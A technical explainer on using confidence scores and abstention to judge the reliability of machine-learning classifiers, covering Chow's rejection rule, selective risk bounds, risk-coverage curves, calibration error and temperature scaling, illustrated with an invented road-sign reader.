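# Confidence scores and abstention as indicators of machine-learning reliability states

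## What would it mean for a confidence score to mark a component as degraded?

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning component computes for each prediction, and that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Engineers who put such components into cars, trains or medical devices need to notice during operation when a component has become unreliable. Counting its mistakes would show this directly, but that requires the right answers, which are usually not available in time. The score comes with every prediction and does not require the right answers, so engineers might use it to judge the component's condition, with high scores meaning "working" and low scores meaning "degraded". Whether that is justified depends on how the component produces the score and on what "degraded" means.

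### From raw scores to abstention

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class out of a fixed set. Take one that receives camera images of road signs and has three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. If it is a neural network, its last layer computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the raw scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

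$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

Suppose an image produces the raw scores 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives class probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model predicts "stop" with a softmax confidence of 0.844, the largest of these probabilities. A second image, of a sign half hidden behind a branch, produces scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, which softmax turns into 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. The model again predicts "stop", but with a confidence of only 0.46.

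Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change it. It compares the classes with one another and has no value for "none of these". A photograph of a cow, which belongs to none of the three classes, still gets three numbers that add up to 1, and the largest cannot be lower than one third. Doubling the first image's raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 0.844 to 0.980.

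The outputs have the form of probabilities, but an output of 0.844 means an 84% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. For many purposes, a weaker property is enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the largest softmax output as their confidence score and need it only to rank predictions well, with correct ones above incorrect ones. They know of no rigorous explanation for why it should do so, and rely on experiments.

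A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.8, the component outputs "stop" for the first image and abstains on the second, giving no prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv write this as a pair of functions, the ordinary classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, which equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Where $g$ is 0, the output is "don't know". Abstention is also called rejection or omission. Any number that ranks predictions can replace the softmax score, including a measure of how much several models disagree.

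Abstention does not make a system safe by itself, because something else then has to act. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, gives several examples. If a car's sign reader gives no answer, the car can use GPS data or alert the driver. If its pedestrian detector gives no answer, the car would probably brake immediately. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the rest of the system has to tolerate the missing output.

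### Why a fault tree may need more than "working" and "failed"

According to *Multi-state system reliability* (Liu, Xiahou and colleagues, 2024), traditional reliability theory assumes that a system and its components either work perfectly or fail completely. The fault tree, a standard tool of the field, builds on that assumption. It is a diagram in which logic gates connect the failures of single components at the bottom to an unwanted event at the top, such as "the train does not brake". An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate does so if at least one has. Given a failure probability for each component, an analyst can compute the probability of the top event.

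Two states are too few when a component can fail in ways that have different consequences. *Fault Tree Analysis with Multistate Components* (Caldarola, 1979) gives the example of an electrical switch, which can be intact, stuck closed or stuck open. If the switch controls a motor, stuck open means that the motor will not start, and stuck closed means that it will not stop. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) describes the general contrast as failing safe versus failing dangerously. A classifier with a threshold can also fail in two ways that a single "failed" event would not distinguish. It can fail to give an answer, which the surrounding system detects, or it can give a wrong one, which the system may well act on.

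Extra states bring rules with them. Caldarola gives every state of a component its own true-or-false variable and then imposes two kinds of restriction: at least one of the variables must be true, since the component is always in some state, and no two may be true together. For a switch with variables $A$ (intact), $B$ (stuck closed) and $C$ (stuck open), this means

$$A \lor B \lor C = 1, \qquad A \land B = A \land C = B \land C = 0.$$

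For example, if the switch is stuck closed with probability 0.1 and stuck open with probability 0.1, it is intact with probability 0.8. An analyst who treats the two failures as independent gets a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that the switch is stuck both ways at once, which is impossible, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that it is intact, instead of 0.8. Portinale and Bobbio note that an ordinary fault tree needs a non-standard gate to exclude the impossible combination.

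A whole system can also have several states, and the analyst can draw one tree for each. *Multi-State Availability Modeling in Practice* (Trivedi, Kim and Yin, 2011) does this for a computer with two boards, each carrying a processor and a memory. After 100 hours of operation, the probability is 84.14% that at least one processor and both memories work, 13.83% that at least one processor and exactly one memory work, and 2.03% that the system is down. These probabilities add up to 100% because the three states do not overlap and cover every case.

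A confidence-defined state is one whose membership depends on comparing a confidence signal with a threshold. Every score is either at or above the threshold or below it, so "confident" and "not confident" exclude each other and together cover every case. These states satisfy Caldarola's restrictions, but the restrictions concern only the logic of the labels, so a state can satisfy them and still have the wrong name.

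### One bad prediction and a bad component

Reliability engineers distinguish failures from faults. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* defines a failure as an event at a specific point in time and a fault as a state of being unable to perform a required function. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) makes the same distinction in its vocabulary entry for *failure*, but cautions that its concept of failure does not apply to items consisting only of software.

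A classifier that misreads a sign would have misread it the day before too, and it may read the next one correctly, so the error does not mean that the network has just broken. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces such errors to insufficiencies in the trained model that stay hidden until certain inputs expose them. Assessing the component therefore requires a rate. Burton takes the probability that the output satisfies the safety requirements, over the inputs that the component will meet in its operating domain, and compares it with an acceptance criterion. Single errors can be acceptable under this scheme, and the requirements may specify how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

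Here, a component is in a degraded state when its true error rate stays above the accepted level over many inputs. The standard definition, in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, is slightly different. Electropedia's *degraded state* (2015) describes performance that is reduced but still acceptable, with the limit of what is acceptable depending on the user's needs. Electropedia's *degradation* (2015) adds that degradation beyond specified limits may be a degraded state or a failure. The two definitions are compatible if the specification sets one limit and the surrounding system's tolerance sets another. Suppose the specification allows an error rate of 5% and the surrounding system can cope with up to 10%. At 7%, the component is degraded under both definitions. At 12%, it is degraded only under the first, because its performance is no longer acceptable.

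A low score is direct evidence only about the prediction it belongs to. The branch is enough to explain the score of 0.46 for the half-hidden sign. A healthy component will produce such scores whenever its inputs are hard, so concluding that the component has degraded requires a further argument about many inputs and how scores relate to errors.

### Four outcomes and a running example

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) sort individual predictions into four outcomes. A prediction is certain if its confidence is above a set threshold and uncertain otherwise, and it is also either correct or incorrect. They expect the surrounding system to be in functional mode when the prediction is certain and in fallback mode when it is uncertain. The critical outcome for safety is a certain but incorrect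 prediction, because the system stays in functional mode despite the error.

The table applies this scheme to a running example, a sign reader under normal conditions, using invented numbers. It covers 10,000 predictions on images from a test set, so the correct answers are known.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Mode of the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | 9,100 | 150 | 9,250 | functional |
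| **Uncertain** | 400 | 350 | 750 | fallback |
| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | |

Without a threshold, the component would be wrong on 500 images, or 5%. Four measures describe what the threshold achieves:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of inputs on which the component answers | 9,250 / 10,000 = 92.5% |
| Selective risk | error rate among the answered inputs only | 150 / 9,250 = 1.62% |
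| Residual error rate | confident errors as a share of all inputs | 150 / 10,000 = 1.5% |
| Error detection rate | share of all errors on which the component abstains | 350 / 500 = 70% |

Selective risk and residual error rate are easy to mix up because they have the same numerator. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain that the first is a conditional probability and the second a joint probability. Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the component has answered. A patient who has just received a diagnosis wants to know this probability. The residual error rate, which they call generalized risk, is the probability that the component will answer the next input and get it wrong. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, which here is 0.0162 × 0.925 = 0.015. The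 two hardly differ at high coverage, but if the component answered only half of its inputs, the residual error rate would be half the selective risk.

The error detection rate corresponds to what functional-safety engineers call diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that built-in tests detect. Zoppi and colleagues use it under another name, as the relative drop in misclassifications that abstention causes. It can also be used to calculate the residual error rate. If 5% of predictions are wrong and abstention catches 70% of those, the residual error rate is 30% of 5%, or 1.5%. Readers who come from reliability engineering can misread "coverage", which here means the share of inputs answered. In the cluster-computer model of Trivedi and colleagues, the coverage factor is the probability that a processor failure is "covered", meaning that it requires only a brief reconfiguration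 and not a reboot of the whole cluster. That is closer to the error detection rate.

None of these measures is enough alone. A component that always abstains has a residual error rate of zero and an error detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because the system never leaves fallback mode. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which covers AI in safety-critical engineering work, therefore combines an upper bound on selective risk with a minimum coverage.

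Suppose an engineer equates "uncertain" with "degraded". The example component would then count as degraded on 750 of the 10,000 images, although it is in normal condition throughout and its prediction was correct on 400 of those 750. All 150 confident errors would count as the work of a healthy component. The uncertain row is still useful for judging single predictions, since 47% of the predictions in it are wrong, against 1.62% in the certain row. But so far, all it tells us about the component is how many of its predictions were uncertain.

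The true error rate depends on that count and on two other numbers:

$$\underbrace{0.075}_{\text{uncertain}} \times \underbrace{0.467}_{\text{wrong if uncertain}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.925}_{\text{certain}} \times \underbrace{0.0162}_{\text{wrong if certain}} \;=\; 0.05$$

During operation, an observer can measure the 0.075 and the 0.925. The other two figures come from the test set, and the scores don't guarantee that they still hold. If 1,000 of the 9,250 certain predictions were wrong instead of 150, the true error rate would be 13.5%, but the component would still abstain 750 times. When is the uncertain row evidence about the component's true reliability?

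## How does a classifier decide when to abstain, and what can be guaranteed?

The running example uses a threshold of 0.8, but we have not yet explained why it should be 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.95. Research on this question began with machines that read printed text. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the system with the lowest expected cost when worn print or device noise had corrupted the characters. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the cost-based model of rejection to a 1970 paper by Chow.

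### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the largest true class probability for the input $x$. If the component answers with that class, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of answering. A rejection costs $d$ whatever the right class is. Rejecting is cheaper when

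$$1 - p_{\max}(x) > d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_{\max}(x) < 1 - d.$$

The system's expected loss is an average over inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimizes it.

If $d = 0.2$, entering fallback mode once is a fifth as bad as misreading a sign, and the threshold is 0.8. Assuming for now that the softmax outputs for the two road-sign images are the true probabilities, answering on the clear stop sign has an expected loss of 1 − 0.844 = 0.156. This is less than 0.2, so the component should answer. For the half-hidden sign, the expected loss is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, so it should abstain. At $d = 0.1$, the threshold would be 0.9 and the component should abstain on both. If $d$ were above two thirds, it should never abstain, because the largest of three class probabilities is always at least one third.

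Errors often differ in severity. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the example of healthcare, where missing a disease is often much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Franc and colleagues' general rule is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and abstain if that cost is above $d$. Suppose that missing a stop sign costs 5 and every other error costs 1. An image has probabilities of 0.10 for "stop", 0.02 for "yield" and 0.88 for "speed limit". Answering "speed limit" has an expected cost of 0.10 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.52, and the other two answers have higher expected costs. With $d = 0.2$, the component should therefore abstain, although its largest class probability is above $1 - d = 0.8$, the threshold for answering when every error costs 1.

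Costs like these can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages. An engineer can instead fix a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, differing only in the value of a threshold. The component should pick the answer with the lowest expected cost and reject when that cost is above the threshold. For some inputs exactly at the threshold, it should choose at random whether to reject.

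When the engineer sets a target for selective risk, the error threshold for single predictions can be looser than the target. Suppose the target is 2%. Half of all inputs carry a 1% chance of error, a quarter carry 4% and the last quarter carry 12%. The component can answer the first three quarters and still meet the target, because the error rate among them is (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04) / 0.75 = 2%. A third of those answers have a 4% chance of being wrong, which is twice the target.

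All of this requires the true class probabilities, but a network's softmax outputs are only estimates. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow's papers covered the case in which the underlying distributions are fully known. If the true probability for the clear stop sign were 0.75 instead of 0.844, the component would still answer at $d = 0.2$, with an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for rejecting. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that a threshold on softmax confidence is optimal if the confidence equals the true probability of being right, but add that real classifiers do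 not always meet this condition.

Franc and colleagues prove that if the threshold is set from data instead of Chow's formula, the score only has to rank inputs in the same order as their true expected losses. The proof doesn't establish how well real scores do this, but an engineer can measure the result of using any score.

### The risk-coverage curve

In terms of the predictor $f$ and the selection function $g$ introduced earlier, coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

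$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $E$ is the average over the inputs that the component will meet, $y$ is the right class, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Each threshold gives a different $g$ and so a different pair of values. Plotting selective risk against coverage for all thresholds produces the risk-coverage curve.

The sign reader's curve passes through a selective risk of 5% at full coverage and 1.62% at 92.5% coverage. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the selective risk at 5% at every coverage. A perfect score would rank all 500 errors below all 9,500 correct predictions, so the selective risk would be zero at any coverage up to 95%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists four main reasons why real curves fall short of the ideal one: some inputs are inherently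 ambiguous, the model may be too weak for the task, the score may rank errors above correct predictions, and a finite validation set adds random variation.

Whether a point on the curve is worth using still depends on the cost of rejection, $d$. With its threshold at 0.8, the sign reader abstains 750 times and avoids 350 errors. At $d = 0.2$, this reduces the total cost over the 10,000 images from 500 to 150 + 750 × 0.2 = 300. At $d = 0.5$, the total is 150 + 375 = 525, which is higher than the 500 it would incur by never abstaining.

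Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but it can also increase it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never makes the answers less accurate if and only if, for any two thresholds, the predictions that score between them are on average no more accurate than those above the higher one. Suppose 1,000 of the sign reader's 9,250 answers score between 0.8 and 0.9 and include only 5 errors, while the 8,250 answers above 0.9 include 145. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would then increase selective risk from 1.62% to 1.76%. The residual error rate would still fall from 1.5% to 1.45%, because a higher threshold can remove confident errors but cannot add any.

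### What it costs never to be wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the end of the curve where the component makes no errors. They prove that the component can reach this point under the strong assumption that the learning algorithm chooses from a fixed set of candidate classifiers, one of which labels every input correctly (the noise-free case). Their strategy keeps every candidate that agrees with all the training labels, and answers only when all the remaining candidates give the input the same label. The correct candidate is always among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong.

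For example, a classifier might label images "day" or "night" from a whole-number brightness value. Each candidate has a cutoff between 1 and 100 and answers "day" at or above it. In the training data, the brightest night image is at 40 and the darkest day image is at 47, so the cutoffs that fit the data are 41 to 47. These candidates all agree on images at 40 or below and at 47 or above, so the classifier answers there and abstains on values from 41 to 46.

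No other strategy that rules out errors with certainty can answer in more cases. Any answer at a brightness of 43, for example, could be wrong, because the training data allow both a cutoff of 41, which would make it "day", and a cutoff of 47, which would make it "night".

The interesting part of the theory is how much a component that never errs can still answer. For a finite set of $N$ candidates and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

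$$\phi \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(N \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If there are fewer possible inputs than candidates, $N$ is the number of possible inputs instead. With 100 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracketed term is about 72.3, so the guaranteed coverage is 27.7% for 100 training examples, 92.8% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 10,000.

The amount of data needed for a given coverage grows in proportion to $N$, whereas the corresponding term in ordinary learning without rejection grows only with the logarithm of $N$. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no strategy can do much better in the worst case. The formula is useless for neural networks because a network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and the number of possible camera images is also extremely large.

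With infinitely many candidates, the guaranteed coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line. In their example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the line passes between them. The candidates are sure to agree only inside polygons whose corners are training points on the arcs. Each polygon touches its arc only at the corners, so a new input falls inside it with probability zero, however many training examples are used. But if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, linear classifiers can make zero errors and still have a useful coverage guarantee. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) later tightened the general coverage bounds, typically by at least a logarithmic factor.

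Real perception tasks usually involve noise. A half-hidden sign may be compatible with two classes, and people sometimes mislabel images. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener do not assume that any candidate is perfect. They show that, under certain conditions, a component that may abstain can perform as well as the best candidate in the set, and that it has to reject a smaller share of inputs as the data grow. But the best candidate may itself make errors, and the strategy is computationally difficult.

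### Guaranteeing a selective risk for a trained network

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a more modest goal, a selective risk that stays below a chosen target with high probability. In return, they need no perfect candidate and make no assumption about the quality of the score. Their algorithm works on a network that has already finished training:

1. The engineer collects $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training the network, and chooses a target for selective risk and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence score.
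2. It takes the score in the middle of the list as a trial threshold. It counts the examples at or above this threshold, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. It computes an upper limit $b$ on the true selective risk by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil.$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, it tries a lower threshold in order to answer more inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
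5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done $k$ rounds, halving the search range each time, and returns the last threshold together with its limit.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ independent answers if the true error rate is $b$. The limit is the value of $b$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely. This is an exact binomial calculation, and Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that no tighter limit is possible in this setting.

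Dividing by $k$ corrects for repeated testing, because each threshold tried is another chance for a lucky sample to make the component look better than it is. With 25,000 examples there are 15 rounds, so if the engineer accepts a total failure probability of 0.001, each round is allowed a fifteenth of that, about 0.00007.

The published proof of this correction is only a sketch. It treats each trial threshold as fixed, but from the second round on, each threshold depends on the errors counted in earlier rounds. An engineer can avoid relying on this step of the proof by splitting the labelled data in two, choosing the threshold on one half and using the other half to compute a single limit.

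Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a photograph collection that was then the main benchmark for image classifiers. In the easier "top-5" version, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The table shows their results for the network ResNet-50 with $\delta = 0.001$. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it.

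| Target selective risk | Error rate on the check images | Coverage on the check images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 38.1% |
| 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| 5% | 4.64% | 88.5% |
| 7% | 6.29% | 94.8% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv called the 2% result unprecedented. The network is long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how quickly coverage falls as the target becomes stricter. In the harder version, where only the network's first choice counts, a 2% target left a coverage of 25.9%. In all the reported experiments, the error rate on the check images was below the guaranteed limit.

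### How many labelled answers a claim needs

The same binomial calculation applies to the sign reader. If its engineers fixed the threshold at 0.8 before they looked at the test set, there is only one test, which needs no correction. Solving the equation with $n = 9{,}250$ answers, $e = 150$ errors and 0.05 on the right side gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate of just under 1.9%, compared with the observed 1.62%. If the engineers had instead found the threshold by a 14-round search over 10,000 examples, with the same total failure probability, the limit would be about 2.0%.

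The residual error rate is calculated over all 10,000 inputs, including those on which the component abstained. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.7%.

Much stricter claims need much more data, even if the component never makes a mistake in testing. With zero errors in $n$ answers, only one term of the sum remains:

$$(1-b)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

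To support a selective risk of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the engineers therefore need about 30,000 labelled answers without a single error. At a coverage of 92.5%, getting that many answers takes about 32,400 labelled images. If one answer were wrong, they would need about 47,000 answers. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 69,000 answers with no errors.

The answers also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but successive frames show the same few signs in the same light. If the component reads one sign correctly in a hundred frames, that is much weaker evidence than reading a hundred different signs correctly.

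### What the limit covers

The 1.9% limit applies to an average over inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not how likely a particular answer is to be right. If many teams each drew their own test set and computed a limit, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below the true selective risk.

The limit applies to the average error rate across answers, not to each answer separately. An answer with a score of 0.81 may be much more likely to be wrong than one with a score of 0.99.

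Subgroups can differ just as much. Suppose 500 of the sign reader's 9,250 answers were for images taken at night and 60 of these were wrong, while the other 8,750 included 90 errors. The error rate would be 12% at night and 1.03% otherwise. The overall limit would still be correct, but a driver who travels only at night would face more than six times the stated rate. To make a claim about night driving, the engineers would have to calculate a separate limit from enough night images to make it useful.

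The limit also does not apply if the environment changes. If half of the answers in use were for night images, the selective risk would be about 6.5%, even if the day and night error rates did not change. The calculation uses only the old labelled data, so its result would still be 1.9%.

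## Do the scores rank right answers above wrong ones?

Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit on selective risk holds for any confidence score. But if the score ranks predictions badly, the component can meet a strict risk target only by abstaining on many correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Only experiments can show how well real scores rank predictions, and most of these experiments test networks on inputs that resemble the training data.

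### Comparing right and wrong predictions in pairs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the baseline for later work in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They compared the softmax confidence of trained networks' right and wrong predictions on test data. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking has 100%.

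| Test images | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence of the wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Right predictions usually scored higher than wrong ones, but the wrong ones often had high scores too. On MNIST, the wrong predictions had a mean score of 0.86, so at least 30% of them must have scored 0.8 or more.

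An AUROC covers all thresholds, so it does not determine what happens at any particular one. The sign reader's 9,500 right and 500 wrong predictions form 4.75 million pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. In 9,100 × 350 of these pairs, or 67.1%, the right prediction is above the threshold and the wrong one is below it. In 400 × 150 of them, or 1.3%, the reverse is true. In the remaining pairs, both predictions are on the same side of the threshold, and either could have the higher score. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 67.1% to 98.7%, although the error detection rate is 70% in every case.

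### Calibration and its error

A score is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the right class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so in practice an engineer groups them into bins and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin. Suppose the sign reader's test results look like this:

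| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | 750 | 400 | 53.3% | 65% | 11.7 points |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,250 | 1,180 | 94.4% | 86% | 8.4 points |
| 0.9 and above | 8,000 | 7,920 | 99.0% | 98% | 1.0 point |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.075 \times 11.7 + 0.125 \times 8.4 + 0.8 \times 1.0 \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

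The sign reader is overconfident in the lowest bin and underconfident in the other two. Comparing only the overall mean confidence (94%) and accuracy (95%) would hide most of this because the gaps partly cancel. The ECE prevents cancellation between bins, but not within them. It gives little weight to the lowest bin, which has the largest gap, because that bin has few predictions. An engineer who cares about the worst case can instead report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error.

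Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, LeNet-5, a small, older network, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. Calibration worsened when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened the training penalty on large weights. They don't claim to have proved causation, but they offer an explanation. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

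### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommend divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An engineer chooses the temperature $T$ that maximizes the average logarithm of the probabilities given to the right classes on labelled validation data. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. With $T = 2$, the clear stop sign's confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629, and the half-hidden sign's from 0.46 to 0.40. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

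Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the validation data and increased the ECE to 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective method for correcting a trained model. Several variants of logistic regression, which are also simple corrections, reduced a small language model's ECE to between 1.4% and 3.2% in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026).

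### Calibration without ranking

Suppose the sign reader gave every prediction a score of 0.95. Since 95% of its predictions are right, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the score could not separate errors from correct predictions, because any threshold would accept or reject them all. Suppose instead that every right prediction scored 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50. The ECE would be about 49 points, yet a threshold of 0.51 would reject every error and accept every correct prediction.

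High confidence on some errors is compatible with perfect calibration. A constant score of 0.983 on MNIST would be calibrated, and its mean confidence on wrong predictions would be 98.3%. The high confidence of wrong predictions in Hendrycks and Gimpel's last column, which they present as evidence that softmax outputs are misleading as probabilities, therefore does not by itself show miscalibration.

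Recent papers disagree about how much calibration matters for abstention. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical classifiers, calls calibration a core requirement. According to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), abstention performance depends only on how well the score ranks inputs. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves selective accuracy unchanged.

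Setting the threshold with Chow's formula requires calibrated scores, whereas finding it from labelled data requires only that the scores are good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After recalibrating the scores, the engineer also has to adjust a threshold found from labelled data. With $T = 2$ and the old threshold of 0.8, the sign reader would abstain even on the clear stop sign.

Temperature scaling is not quite an increasing transformation of the confidence, so it can change the ranking. With two classes it cannot. If the winning class leads by $\Delta$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, and a larger lead gives a higher confidence at any temperature. With three or more classes, the confidence also depends on how the other raw scores are spread out. Rabanser and Papernot, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two inputs:

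| Raw scores | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

A higher temperature gives the losing classes more weight. In the lower row, the strongest losing class is only 0.1 behind the top class, so it has almost no more weight to gain. In the upper row, both losing classes gain a lot, so the confidence falls further and the order of the two rows reverses.

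The two inputs above swap places at a temperature of about 1.72 and stay swapped at every higher temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect a vanishingly small set of inputs, because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is too strong, since the order can stay reversed after the confidences cross. How often this happens with a real network has to be measured, and in their experiments temperature scaling made little difference to selective accuracy.

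Other calibration methods can damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy, so predictions in the same bin become tied. If the sign reader's engineers applied it to the three bins above, the component could operate only at coverages of 80%, 92.5% and 100%, unless it chose at random among tied predictions. Calibration that creates no new ties still leaves some differences in risk undetected. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) points out that predictions with the same calibrated confidence can differ in their risk of being wrong. Predictions scored 0.9 could be right 95% of the time by day and 60% at night, but 90% overall.

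### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real selective classifier with a perfect ranking of the same predictions. If $a$ is the accuracy at full coverage, the perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of 1 at any coverage $c$ up to $a$, and of $a/c$ above that. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this value minus the real selective accuracy. At the sign reader's coverage of 92.5%, the gap is 100% − 98.38% = 1.62 points. They bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

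$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | What it measures | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the answered inputs | collect several labels per image to estimate it |
| Approximation | extra errors because the model falls short of the best possible classifier | use a larger or better pretrained model |
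| Ranking | accuracy lost by answering a worse selection of inputs than a perfect ranking would | use a score with more information |
| Statistical | random variation in a finite test set, shrinking with $1/\sqrt{n}$ | collect more labelled data |
| Miscellaneous | imperfect training, distribution shift, tied scores and errors in setting the threshold | adapt the model to new conditions, store scores more precisely |

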